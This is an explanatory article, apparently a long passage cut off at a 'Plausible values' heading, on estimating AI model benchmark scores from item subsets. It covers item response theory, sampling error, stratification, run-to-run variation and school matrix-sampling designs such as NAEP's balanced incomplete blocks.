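# Testing AI models on part of a benchmark: matrix sampling, item response models and adaptive tests

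## Benchmark scores and item response models

Developers, academic groups and governments measure AI models mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a collection of questions or tasks with a way of marking each answer. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, while in SWE-bench a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software. Each question or task is called an item, and evaluators usually run a model on every item and report the share it gets right.

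That practice is expensive, and it gives every item the same weight, including items that every current model passes. School examiners faced both problems decades ago. Some large assessments give each pupil only a planned part of the test (matrix sampling), and adaptive tests choose each question based on the pupil's earlier answers. Whether an AI model can get a trustworthy score from part of a benchmark depends on what the evaluator wants the score for and how well the model's answers predict its answers to the remaining items. To make that prediction, many researchers use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing.

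### The response matrix and the cost of filling it

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) begins with the response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item, with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one. A hundred models tested on a thousand questions produce 100,000 entries. The average of a complete row is that model's full-benchmark score, and the average of a column is the share of models that answer the item correctly.

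When the rows are sorted from strong to weak models and the columns from easy to hard items, the 1s tend to gather on one side of a diagonal. If that diagonal were perfectly sharp, an evaluator could find the column where a new model starts to fail and fill in the rest of its row without running the remaining items. The diagonal is much less sharp in real matrices, but any method must still use some version of this pattern to beat a random draw of items.

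Most of the matrix is empty. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, point out that nobody runs a model on every benchmark, just as no student takes every test. The gaps are especially clear for agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 recorded attempts by 54 models on nine benchmarks. Only nine of the models appear on all the benchmarks, and the paper attributes the gaps to cost.

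Running a full benchmark can be expensive. When Stanford researchers released HELM, a collection of 42 test scenarios, in 2022, the fees for testing one commercial model on it ranged from $85 to $10,926, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine agent benchmarks. That paid for one run of each combination, and eight runs of each would cost roughly $320,000. Newer models can still be expensive to test. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, lists 275 million output tokens for Anthropic's November 2026 model on an index of nine benchmarks, on its results page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At the listed price of $40 per million tokens, the output alone would cost about $11,000.

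Developers also pay for repeated runs, because they test many versions of a system before releasing one. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one run through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software tasks, at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models, and a development cycle can involve dozens of runs.

Running a model on every item in a benchmark does not by itself make its score trustworthy, because the items can be faulty. Truong, Goodman and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics problems, contain errors, some as trivial as a grader that accepts "$7" and rejects "$7.00". They also report that removing the faulty items lifts the model DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second place among eleven, with its score rising from 80.9% to 94.6%. Deletion alone can't account for the whole rise, because removing 8.8% of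 the items could bring a score of 80.9% to at most 88.7%.

### Four things an evaluator may want

The obvious quantity to estimate from a shortened test is the full-benchmark score, the average a model would get if it answered every item. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) runs a new model on a small set of items and estimates its average over all of them. The natural measure of success is the estimation error, the absolute difference in percentage points between the estimated and actual scores.

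Often people only want a ranking. Someone choosing between two coding assistants may not care whether they score 60% and 55% or 40% and 35%. A shortened test can get the order right and the scores badly wrong. For example, CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts, and now scores models on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra gets 72% on the 40. If it also solves the 30 dropped questions, its score on the whole set is 84%. The order of the strongest models should hardly change, since the dropped questions could not distinguish between them.

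Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found the same pattern across eight agent benchmarks. With the best selection method in each of five checks, the rank correlation between the shortened and the full test (1 means an identical order) stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. The accuracy of predicted scores fell much more. The share of variation between agents that the predictions explained dropped from 0.90 in the easiest check to 0.54 when Ndzomga split the agents at random. It was 0.65 when the test agents ran on an unfamiliar scaffold, the software around a model that handles its tools and memory.

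Rank correlations make a method look somewhat better than it is. With Kendall's τ, a stricter version, the share of model pairs in the right order is (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.80 means that one pair in ten is reversed. The reversed pairs are presumably those with close scores, and a buyer deciding between the two best models is comparing two models with close scores.

An ability estimate places a model on a scale that does not depend on which items it answered. It is therefore well suited to comparing models that answered different items, where raw percentages could mislead. The scale has its own units, so an evaluator who wants a percentage score has to convert the estimate. Maia Polo and colleagues take the model's actual score on each item it answered and its predicted chance of success on each of the others, then average over all items. This conversion can be inaccurate even when the ability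 estimate is accurate, because it needs good predictions for every unanswered item, including odd and faulty ones.

Finally, an evaluator may only need to know whether a model scores above or below a threshold. Suppose a company will deploy a model only if it scores at least 80%. An estimation error of four points would not change the decision for a model at 60%, but it could for a model at 79%. A low average error across many models is therefore weak evidence that a method will decide correctly, because that depends on its accuracy near the threshold. A ranking is not enough either, because the best of ten models can still score below 80%.

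### From ability to the chance of a correct answer

Item response theory supplies the link between a model's answers on some items and its likely answers on the rest. (The word "model" now has two uses; the statistical kind will be an "item response model".) The version that AI researchers use most gives the chance that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

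Here b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of a correct answer is one half. The chance rises towards 1 as ability increases and falls towards 0 as it decreases, and higher discrimination makes the change steeper around b. With b = 0 and a = 1.5, a model at θ = 1 succeeds 82% of the time and a model at θ = −1 succeeds 18% of the time. With a = 0.5, the two figures are 62% and 38%, so a single answer to that item is much weaker evidence about which model is better.

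The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, and neither does stretching the scale if a shrinks in proportion. Statisticians usually fix the scale by setting the average ability of the models in the original data to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 2 then means only that a model is two standard deviations above that group's average.

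Four versions of the formula are in common use, and their names count the properties of each item that they let vary.

| Item response model | Chance of a correct answer | What varies between items |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (Rasch) | 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))) | Difficulty |
| Two-parameter | 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) | Difficulty, discrimination |
| Three-parameter | c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) | The same, plus guessing |
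| Four-parameter | c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) | The same, plus slips |

The one-parameter version is called the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. If we multiply together the probabilities of all of an AI model's answers, θ and the answers appear together only in the term exp(θ × number correct). So once we know how many items the AI model got right, knowing which ones adds nothing about its ability. Truong and Koyejo conclude that the percentage correct on an AI benchmark is a full summary of ability if the Rasch model holds, but loses information if items differ in discrimination. Under the two-parameter version, the full summary is a count of correct answers, each weighted by its item's a.

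The guessing parameter c is the probability that a model with very low ability gets an item right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing succeeds about a quarter of the time, so c is around 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Very weak models can also score above zero on tasks that aren't multiple choice. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

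The slip parameter sets the upper end of the curve, which in the four-parameter version levels off at d instead of 1. Even the most able model then fails the item with probability 1 − d. The grader that rejects "$7.00" causes slips, because greater mathematical ability doesn't prevent the rejection. Leaving slips out does the most harm to strong models. Without them, the curve gives a very able model almost no chance of failing an easy item, so such a failure pulls its ability estimate down.

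The four-parameter version is not always suitable, because an item's floor and ceiling can be hard to estimate. Evidence about the floor comes mostly from weak models and evidence about the ceiling mostly from strong ones, and a response matrix may contain few of either. Even a and b are hard to fit reliably, and simulation studies and audits of fitted values give reasons to doubt their estimates.

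### Estimating ability once the items are known

Researchers first calibrate the items, estimating the properties of each one from the answers of models that have already taken the whole benchmark. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) did this with 102 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results run by the company Hugging Face. They then held the item properties, a and b, fixed and estimated one number, θ, for each model they wanted to test.

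The best estimate of θ is the value that makes the model's actual answers most probable. For any θ, the probability of those answers is the product of P for every item the model got right and 1 − P for every item it got wrong. In the two-parameter version, the best estimate is the ability at which the expected weighted count of correct answers equals the observed weighted count.

If a model gets eight out of ten items right, and every item has a = 1.5 and b = 0, its estimated ability is the value that predicts 80% success, ln(0.8/0.2)/1.5, or 0.92. If another model gets eight out of ten right on harder items, with the same a but b = 1, its estimate is 1.92. The raw scores are equal, but the estimated abilities are one standard deviation apart. Evaluators need this kind of comparison when models have answered different parts of a benchmark.

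When a model gets all ten right, the procedure can't produce a finite estimate of θ, because a higher value always fits better. Hofmann and colleagues avoid this by adding a prior, an assumption that extreme abilities are rare, which pulls the estimate towards the middle.

When two models have answered the same items, the two-parameter model's ability estimate depends only on the number of correct answers, weighted by each item's discrimination. If two items have the same discrimination, passing the hard one and failing the easy one gives the same estimate as the reverse. Difficulty affects the estimate through the evaluator's choice of items, so Hofmann and colleagues' statement that a correct answer on an easy item affects the estimate differently from a correct answer on a hard one is true when models have answered different items.

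### One dimension and independent answers

All of this assumes that a single ability underlies the answers to every item. It also assumes local independence, which means that among models of equal ability, knowing whether a model got one item right doesn't help predict whether it got another right. Local independence allows us to multiply the probabilities together.

Using a single ability dimension is a strong assumption for a benchmark with mixed contents. HLE-Diamond, a hard exam in the Artificial Analysis index, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on reasoning, but they score 58% and 50% on knowledge. One number per model can't reproduce both the tie and the eight-point gap, although with 500 questions in each half some of the contrast could be chance. Ndzomga's data suggest a similar problem for agents. Results on two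 tasks from the same benchmark correlated at 0.30 on average for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and at only 0.03 for Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. Most of the browsing results come from single noisy attempts, which lowers the correlations, so the tasks could still depend on a common ability, but the result on any one task gives very little information about it.

Maia Polo and colleagues describe each model by several abilities instead of one. Hofmann and colleagues tried that and got worse results, so they used a separate one-dimensional scale for each benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that anyone who uses a one-dimensional item response model should check carefully that a single ability mainly determines the answers. Evaluators can check this only if someone publishes the results for each item.

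Local independence tends to fail when items share material. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase, its test of office work, all from just four scenarios. A model that misreads one scenario may fail several tasks for the same reason. Treating those failures as independent evidence makes the ability estimate look more certain than it is.

### Information and the standard error

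How much does one answer narrow down a model's ability? The two-parameter version has an exact measure, called information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of passing. An item is therefore most informative for models whose ability matches its difficulty, and its information is at most a²/4. Under local independence, the information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total.

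For a model at θ = 0, an item with a = 1.5 and difficulty 0 has P = 0.5 and gives information of 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56. An item with the same a and difficulty 3 has P = 0.011 and gives 0.024. The model will almost certainly fail the harder item, so we learn very little when it does. Ten items of difficulty 0 give total information of 5.6 and a standard error of 0.42. Ten items of difficulty 3 give a standard error of about 2, which is close to useless on a scale where the calibration models have a standard deviation of 1. It would take around 230 items of difficulty 3 to match the ten of difficulty 0. For a model at θ = 3, the information and standard errors for the two difficulties are swapped.

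Halving the standard error to 0.21 takes forty items, even when the items are good. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so items with half the discrimination (a = 0.75) carry a quarter of the information at their best point, and we would need forty of them to match ten good ones. Guessing also reduces information, because some of the correct answers are luck. With a guessing floor of 0.25, the information from the item of difficulty 0 drops from 0.56 to 0.34.

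The saving comes from leaving out uninformative items when a benchmark mixes them with informative ones. Near θ = 0, a difference of 0.42 in ability changes the chance of passing one of the ten well-placed items by about 16 percentage points. That is also the ordinary standard error of a percentage based on ten questions with a 50% chance of success on each, so on ten identical items the item response model does no better than counting correct answers. The standard error of 0.42 is also calculated as if the values of a and b were exactly right, but in practice they are estimates.

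The 30 physics questions that Artificial Analysis dropped from CritPt are an example. For frontier models, P is close to 1 on those questions and the information is close to zero, but for a much weaker model they may be the only informative questions in the set. Using HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model whose ability rose steadily from −7 to +7 through training. The most informative items shifted from the easiest to the hardest. No single short list of items can measure models well at both ends of that range, which is the argument for choosing items adaptively.

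### Early use on language models

The formulas are much older than language models. The psychometrician Frederic Lord published on the two-parameter approach in 1952, Rasch published his book in 1960, and Allan Birnbaum published the standard treatment of the logistic version in 1968. Maia Polo and colleagues trace the idea of applying the formulas to language models to Lalor and colleagues, who proposed in 2016 to measure models by an unobserved ability instead of accuracy. In 2021 Vania and colleagues used item response models to study which popular benchmarks no longer distinguished between strong models.

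Also in 2021, Rodriguez and colleagues used item difficulty and model ability to rebuild a leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. According to Ndzomga, their rankings were more stable than rankings by average accuracy and could make evaluation more reliable when only a few items were available. They also used the fitted values to find faulty questions. Zhuang and colleagues added adaptive testing in 2023, but they too ranked models by ability. As far as Maia Polo and colleagues knew in 2024, nobody had yet used item response theory to estimate a language model's full-benchmark score from a subset of its items.

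## Sampling theory: what a random subset of questions guarantees

An evaluator can estimate a model's full-benchmark score without an item response model by drawing items at random and averaging the model's results on them. Random sampling alone is enough to estimate the likely size of the error, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which items are hard. The guarantee also holds for a model far stronger than any tested before.

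### The standard error of a random subset

Suppose a benchmark has N items and the evaluator draws n of them, with every set of n items equally likely. Let p be the model's full-benchmark score, and let d be its result on an item (1 or 0) minus p. The values of d sum to zero over the whole benchmark, and their average over the drawn items is the error in the estimate of p.

Every item has the same chance, n/N, of entering the subset, so the error is zero on average. Its variance takes a few more steps:

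1. Whether a given item enters is a yes-or-no event with variance v = n(N − n)/N².
2. Each item drawn leaves one place fewer for the others, so the entries of any two items have a small negative covariance, −v/(N − 1).
3. The variance of the sum of the drawn d's is therefore v times the sum of all d², minus v/(N − 1) times the sum of the products of different d's.
4. Because the d's add up to zero, that sum of products equals minus the sum of d². The total is v × N/(N − 1) times the sum of d².

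Dividing by n² and writing σ² for the average of d² gives a standard error of

cσ, where c = sqrt((N − n) / (n(N − 1)))

This c is unrelated to the guessing parameter of the item response models. When answers are either right or wrong, σ² = p(1 − p).

For a model whose true score on MMLU's 14,042 items is 70%, the formula gives:

| Items answered | Standard error (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|
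| 100 | 4.6 | ±9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | ±2.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |
| 14,042 | 0 | 0 |

The part of c that depends on N is called the finite-population correction, and it has little effect until the subset is a large share of the benchmark. A thousand items drawn from a million would give a standard error of 1.45 points instead of 1.40. So the number of items drawn matters much more than the percentage. A fifth of MMLU is about 2,800 items and gives a standard error of 0.8 points. HumanEval has only 164 programming tasks, so a fifth of it is 33 items and gives a standard error of 7.2 points.

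Measured errors agree with the formula. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random subsets from each of 12 text benchmarks and compared models' subset scores with their full scores. With 2% of MMLU, the average absolute error was 2.27 points. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error, so the formula predicts 2.2 points for a model that scores 70% and 2.4 for one that scores 50%.

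The 95% ranges in the table assume that the error follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for very small subsets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that error bars built this way are adequate for benchmarks with thousands of items but not for small, specialised ones. In the extreme case where a model gets 20 out of 20, putting its observed score into p(1 − p) gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true score of 86% would get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

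### Drawing a fixed number from each subject

A random draw can, by chance, include too many law questions and too few physics questions. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the benchmark into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number of items from each. Under proportional allocation, a subject with 10% of the benchmark's items gets 10% of the sample.

Stratifying by subject removes the part of the variance that comes from differences between the subjects' average scores. If a model scores 90% on one half of a benchmark and 50% on the other, its overall score is 70% and σ² is 0.21. The variances within the halves are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17, so stratifying by half cuts the variance by 19%. With 100 items, the standard error falls from 4.6 to 4.1 percentage points. If the model scored 75% and 65% instead, the variance would fall by only about 1%, so stratifying by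 subject is useful only when the model is much better at some subjects than at others.

Measured gains in precision vary a lot. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, a 2024 paper on image classifiers, used stratification and corrected the estimate with predictions of the model's performance. These methods improved precision up to tenfold on one dataset and modestly on another, depending on how accurate the predictions were. For language models, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a 2-billion-parameter model to sort the questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, into five strata for testing a larger model. With proportional allocation, the squared error was 91% of that from plain random sampling, so the standard error was only about 4% lower.

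The evaluator can also take more items from strata where the model's results vary more. Neyman allocation does this by making each stratum's sample proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives both Neyman and proportional allocation from the same minimisation problem. Neyman allocation gives the lowest variance, while proportional allocation gives the tightest error bound that doesn't require knowing how results vary within strata. In the example with scores of 90% and 50%, Neyman allocation would lower the variance from 0.17 to 0.16 if the evaluator already knew the two standard deviations.

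In practice, testers have to estimate the variance within each stratum. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark system for Chinese language models, first runs each model on 5% of every stratum and uses the results to allocate the rest of the budget. In a stratum of 200 items, the pilot has ten, and a model with a true score of 90% passes all ten about a third of the time. The estimated variance would then be zero, and the stratum would seem to need no more sampling. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) found only modest gains from optimal allocation in two applications outside AI testing, even with the true variances known, and recommends proportional allocation as the default. That seems right for benchmarks too, because proportional allocation takes no extra work when the subject labels already exist and rarely does harm.

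### When every model answers the same subset

The standard error describes one model's score at a time. Evaluators usually give every model the same random subset, so the models' errors are correlated. If the subset contains too many hard items, nearly every score will be too low.

Ling and colleagues call the average error across all M models the common shift. It equals the average pass rate of the drawn items minus the average pass rate of the whole benchmark. To find its size, they assume that every model has the same variance σ² and that the results of any two models, compared item by item, have the same correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then c² times the average entry of an M-by-M table, with σ² in the M diagonal cells and ρσ² in all the others. The standard deviation of the common shift is therefore

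cσ × sqrt(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Only the term (1 − ρ)/M shrinks as the number of models grows. With 100 MMLU items, cσ is 4.6 points. If ρ is 0.3, the shift has a standard deviation of 2.8 points for ten models and 2.5 for a hundred. Adding more models cannot bring it below 2.5, because they all answer the same items, but adding more items can.

The correlation is almost always positive. Across 50 benchmarks, Ling and colleagues found positive covariance in an average of 99.4% of model pairs, which they attribute to similar architectures, overlapping training data and training one model on another's outputs. Their evidence that the covariances are equal is weaker. Their similarity score averages 92.4%, which still allows the covariances to have a standard deviation of about 40% of their mean. The simple formula is therefore an approximation, but the shift exists regardless, because its exact standard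 deviation is c times the standard deviation of the items' pass rates.

The same model explains why most random subsets are good and a few are bad for every model at once. Each model's error behaves like

cσ × (sqrt(ρ) × G + sqrt(1 − ρ) × Z)

where G and Z are independent standard normal variables. G is drawn once per subset and shared by all the models, while each model has its own Z. With many models the Z's average out, so the typical error in a given draw depends almost entirely on how far G is from zero. Most of the time it isn't far, and near zero the typical error barely changes with G. In the MMLU example, with ρ at 0.3, G lies between −1 and 1 in about two thirds of draws, and the average error across models is then between 3.0 and 3.7 points. In about one draw in twenty, G is beyond 2 in either direction. The average error then exceeds 5.3 points, with scores shifted by at least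 5 points in the same direction on average.

Correlation concentrates the error in fewer draws without raising the average error over many draws, which stays at 0.8cσ whatever ρ is. An evaluator who uses one subset for years gets only one draw of G, and if that draw is bad, a good average over 10,000 draws doesn't help. In the recorded results at 2% of the items, the average error across models had a mean of 2.27 points and a standard deviation of 0.75 for MMLU, compared with a mean of 2.67 and a standard deviation of 1.50 for HellaSwag. BestRand, which Ling and colleagues propose, is meant to avoid bad draws by first checking candidate subsets with a few models.

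### Comparing two models on the same items

A shared shift distorts a comparison between two models much less than it distorts their individual scores, because subtracting one model's error from the other's cancels G. The difference then has a standard error of cσ × sqrt(2(1 − ρ)). With 100 MMLU items, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 points if the two models answer separate random subsets. If they answer the same subset, it is 5.4 points when ρ is 0.3 and 4.1 when ρ is 0.6, which is still about as large as the error in a single score.

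The cancellation is exact only if the two models have the same σ. A model at 95% has a σ of 0.22 and a model at 70% has 0.46, so a harder-than-average subset lowers the weaker model's score more. Models with close scores have nearly equal σ, and those are the comparisons that need the precision.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the differences item by item whenever two models have answered the same questions, and calls the reduction in variance "free". At a correlation of 0.5 his formula halves the variance. (His worked example gives a reduction of one third, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

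Testing every model on the same random subset doesn't help an evaluator who compares a score with a fixed threshold, because the threshold stays the same whether the subset is easy or hard. A hard subset can make every model near an 80% requirement appear to miss it. Giving each model its own random subset would make the errors independent, so they would average out over a group of models, but it would also make comparisons between any two models less precise.

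### Run-to-run variation

So far the model's answer to each item has been fixed, as it is in a response matrix. A language model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Let D be the variance between items in the model's chance of success, and R the average variance of repeated answers to the same item. For single right-or-wrong answers, D + R = p(1 − p). If the model answers each of the n drawn items K times, the variance of the estimate around the model's long-run score is

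D(N − n) / (n(N − 1)) + R/(nK)

The first term is zero when the model answers the whole benchmark, but the second remains. Miller considers a case in which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that D is 1/12 and R is 1/6. A single run on all 164 HumanEval tasks would have a standard error of 3.2 points from run-to-run variation alone, compared with 0.3 points for MMLU. On a small benchmark, a subset estimate two points from the recorded full score may be no further off than a second full run would be.

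Repeating answers reduces only the second term. In Miller's case, two answers per item cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding new items, while any are left, reduces the error more than repeating old ones. With 1,000 answers in total, the standard error is 1.6 points for 1,000 items answered once and 2.2 points for 250 items answered four times. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, is a risky way to reduce the variation between runs. Miller shows that it can turn that variation into variation between items, which repeats cannot reduce, and it can also change the average score.

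Run-to-run variation matters more when models are compared on the same items, because pairing cancels much of the variation between items but none of the variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation is usually larger in paired comparisons. For two training runs from the same starting point, tested on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of items was about a sixth of the standard error from run-to-run variation in the answers. Repeated answers therefore help a great deal when a benchmark has no more items. Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval for a significant result if the analyst ignores the pairing, 8 points with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

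Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a true difference of three percentage points between two models four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. If the models' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items and correlate at 0.5, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 730 items when run-to-run variation has been removed, and about 3,600 with one answer per item.

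### The benchmark as a sample of a wider domain

People usually run HumanEval to find out how well a model writes code in general, so its 164 tasks are themselves a sample. Miller treats the benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen, unlimited pool. The variance of the full-benchmark score around the score on that pool is σ²/N. Adding the variance from drawing a subset gives almost exactly σ²/n, because the finite-population correction cancels. A model that is tested on all 164 tasks and scores 50% has no subset error, but as an estimate of its score on the wider pool, that result has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points.

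Related questions make this error larger. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. In Miller's calculation with Anthropic models, treating passages rather than questions as independent raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. An evaluator who only wants to estimate the full-benchmark score can ignore this if they draw single questions at random, because the formula cσ holds however the questions are related. If they draw whole passages, the related questions increase the subset error.

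The larger difficulty is that nobody draws benchmark questions at random from a domain. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks and compared each benchmark with an even spread from easiest to hardest. To match that spread, the items in ten of the benchmarks would have to shift in difficulty by an average of at least a tenth of the range. An even spread is a neutral default, not necessarily the right target. But the mix of difficulties affects the gap between two models, and sometimes their order, because models can be nearly tied on easy items and far apart on hard ones. A random subset reproduces the benchmark's mix on average, whether or not that mix suits the purpose of the test.

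Wording is another source of error that the formulas leave out. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) describe a benchmark as a two-stage sample, first of concepts and then of ways to phrase them. People who write a benchmark together tend to phrase questions alike, so errors from phrasing may not average out across items. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, with many rewordings of each question. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original wording gave a systematically higher or lower score than the rewordings, by up to 15 points. The models had between one and seven billion parameters, and much stronger models are probably less sensitive to wording. Where such a bias exists, though, testing a model on every item in the benchmark does not reduce it.

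## School assessments that give each pupil part of the test

School surveys give different pupils different items, a method called matrix sampling. It samples both the rows (pupils) and the columns (items) of the response matrix. This avoids the common shift, the error that all models share when they answer the same random subset of items. Matrix sampling gives an accurate average for the group but only a rough estimate for each pupil.

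### From item sampling to national surveys

*The Utilization of Item Sampling in Evaluation Studies and Educational Research* (Cahen, 1970) traces the use of this idea back to at least 1932, but much of the early theory came from Frederic Lord around 1960. *Estimating Norms by Item Sampling* (Lord, 1961) compares two ways of collecting 7,000 answers to a 70-item test in order to describe a population of 1,000 people. A researcher could give the whole test to 100 people, or seven items to each of the 1,000. On real data, the second method usually estimated the distribution of scores slightly better.

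To see why, suppose the 1,000 people average 50% and their scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 100 randomly chosen people has a standard error of 1.9 points, because the 900 people left out may do better or worse. If all 1,000 people answer seven random items each, nobody is left out and the standard error is about half a point. Lord's measured advantage was smaller, probably because he was estimating the whole distribution, and seven answers give little information about how far a person is from the average.

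According to *BIB Spiraling*, a guide from the American Institutes for Research, Lord showed in 1962 that many people taking one item each give a smaller standard error than fewer people taking many items. Surveys give each pupil more than one item because recruiting pupils costs money. An evaluator comparing ten AI models has only ten test-takers, however little each answer costs, and so can't replace long tests of a few models with short tests of thousands.

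The name "multiple matrix sampling" comes from a 1973 book by David Shoemaker, but the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) was already using the method by then. When NAEP began in 1969, groups of up to 12 pupils listened to a tape recording of the questions in sessions of less than an hour (Beaton, Rogers and colleagues, 2011, *From The NAEP Primer*). Everyone in a session had to answer the same booklet, and other sessions covered the remaining items. The design also had a political purpose, because state and local leaders feared a national curriculum. The National Academies' *Evaluation of "Redesigning the National Assessment of Educational Progress"* lists matrix sampling among the features that kept NAEP from looking like a federal test of such a curriculum.

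*Considerations for the use of plausible values in large-scale assessments* (Jewsbury, Jia and Gonzalez, 2024) reports that NAEP's mathematics assessment for 13- and 14-year-olds has about 150 items, which would take one pupil about five hours. Each pupil answers only some of them, and typically spends 60 minutes on the questions. The international surveys TIMSS, PISA and PIRLS also give each pupil only part of the test. The 2007 TIMSS mathematics assessment had 215 items in 14 blocks, and each pupil received two blocks, according to *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments* (Gonzalez and Rutkowski).

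### A balanced design with five blocks

NAEP's early booklets had no items in common. In 1984 its new contractor, the Educational Testing Service, introduced overlapping booklets, using a type of design that Lord had suggested for tests in 1965. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) publishes a small version in NCES's *Example of a BIB Design*. It divides the items into five blocks, A to E, and puts two blocks in each of ten booklets:

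| Booklet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | A | B | C | D | E | A | B | C | D | E |
| Second block | B | C | D | E | A | C | D | E | A | B |

Every block appears in four booklets, and every pair of blocks appears together exactly once. Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design. It is balanced because all blocks appear equally often, as do all pairs, and incomplete because no booklet contains every block. Each block also comes first twice and second twice, so pupils' tiredness affects all the blocks equally. This ordering is unnecessary for a language model that gets each question in a separate conversation.

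Because the blocks are paired, some pupils answer both A and D, so statisticians can directly calculate how strongly results on the two blocks correlate. They can do the same for every pair of items, and NAEP's statisticians used these correlations to check whether one ability was enough to explain the results.

Within each session, NAEP hands out the booklets in rotation, so pupils sitting together usually have different ones. This spreads each block across more schools, with fewer pupils answering it in each. The spread lowers the error because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. Models from the same developer also resemble each other, so an evaluator should avoid giving one block mostly to one developer's models.

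Giving each pair of b blocks its own booklet takes b(b − 1)/2 booklets, which is 10 for five blocks but 91 for TIMSS's fourteen. TIMSS instead put each block in two booklets. Another way to use fewer booklets is to put three blocks in each. With seven blocks, the seven booklets ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB and GAC contain every pair exactly once. An evaluator with seven models could give each one a different booklet, which is 43% of the full test.

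### How few items each pupil can answer

Gonzalez and Rutkowski tested how few items a survey can put in each booklet. They simulated 4,000 pupils and 56 items using the two-parameter item response model, and gave each pupil 8, 16, 24 or all 56 items. Half the pupils belonged to a stronger group and half to a weaker one, and the groups' true average abilities differed by 1.39. They averaged the results over 100 simulations.

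| Items per pupil | Answers per item | Correlation of estimated with true ability | Estimated gap between groups | Correlation of estimated with true difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 570 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 1,150 | 0.93 | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| 24 | 1,700 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 56 | 4,000 | 0.97 | 1.36 | 1.00 |

The estimated average ability of all the pupils was within 0.03 of the true value at every test length, so eight items per pupil were enough to estimate the average. The estimates of item difficulty also remained accurate, because each item still had hundreds of answers. The estimates for individual pupils lost much more accuracy. A correlation of 0.87 leaves an uncertainty of about half a standard deviation in each pupil's ability. Gonzalez and Rutkowski considered 24 items sufficient for reporting individual scores.

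The estimated gap between the groups also shrank, by about a fifth with eight items per pupil. This happens because the prior pulls every estimate towards the overall average, and the pull is stronger when pupils answer few items. Real surveys would do somewhat worse than this, because the simulated pupils followed the item response model perfectly and the items' difficulties were close to most pupils' abilities.

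### Plausible values

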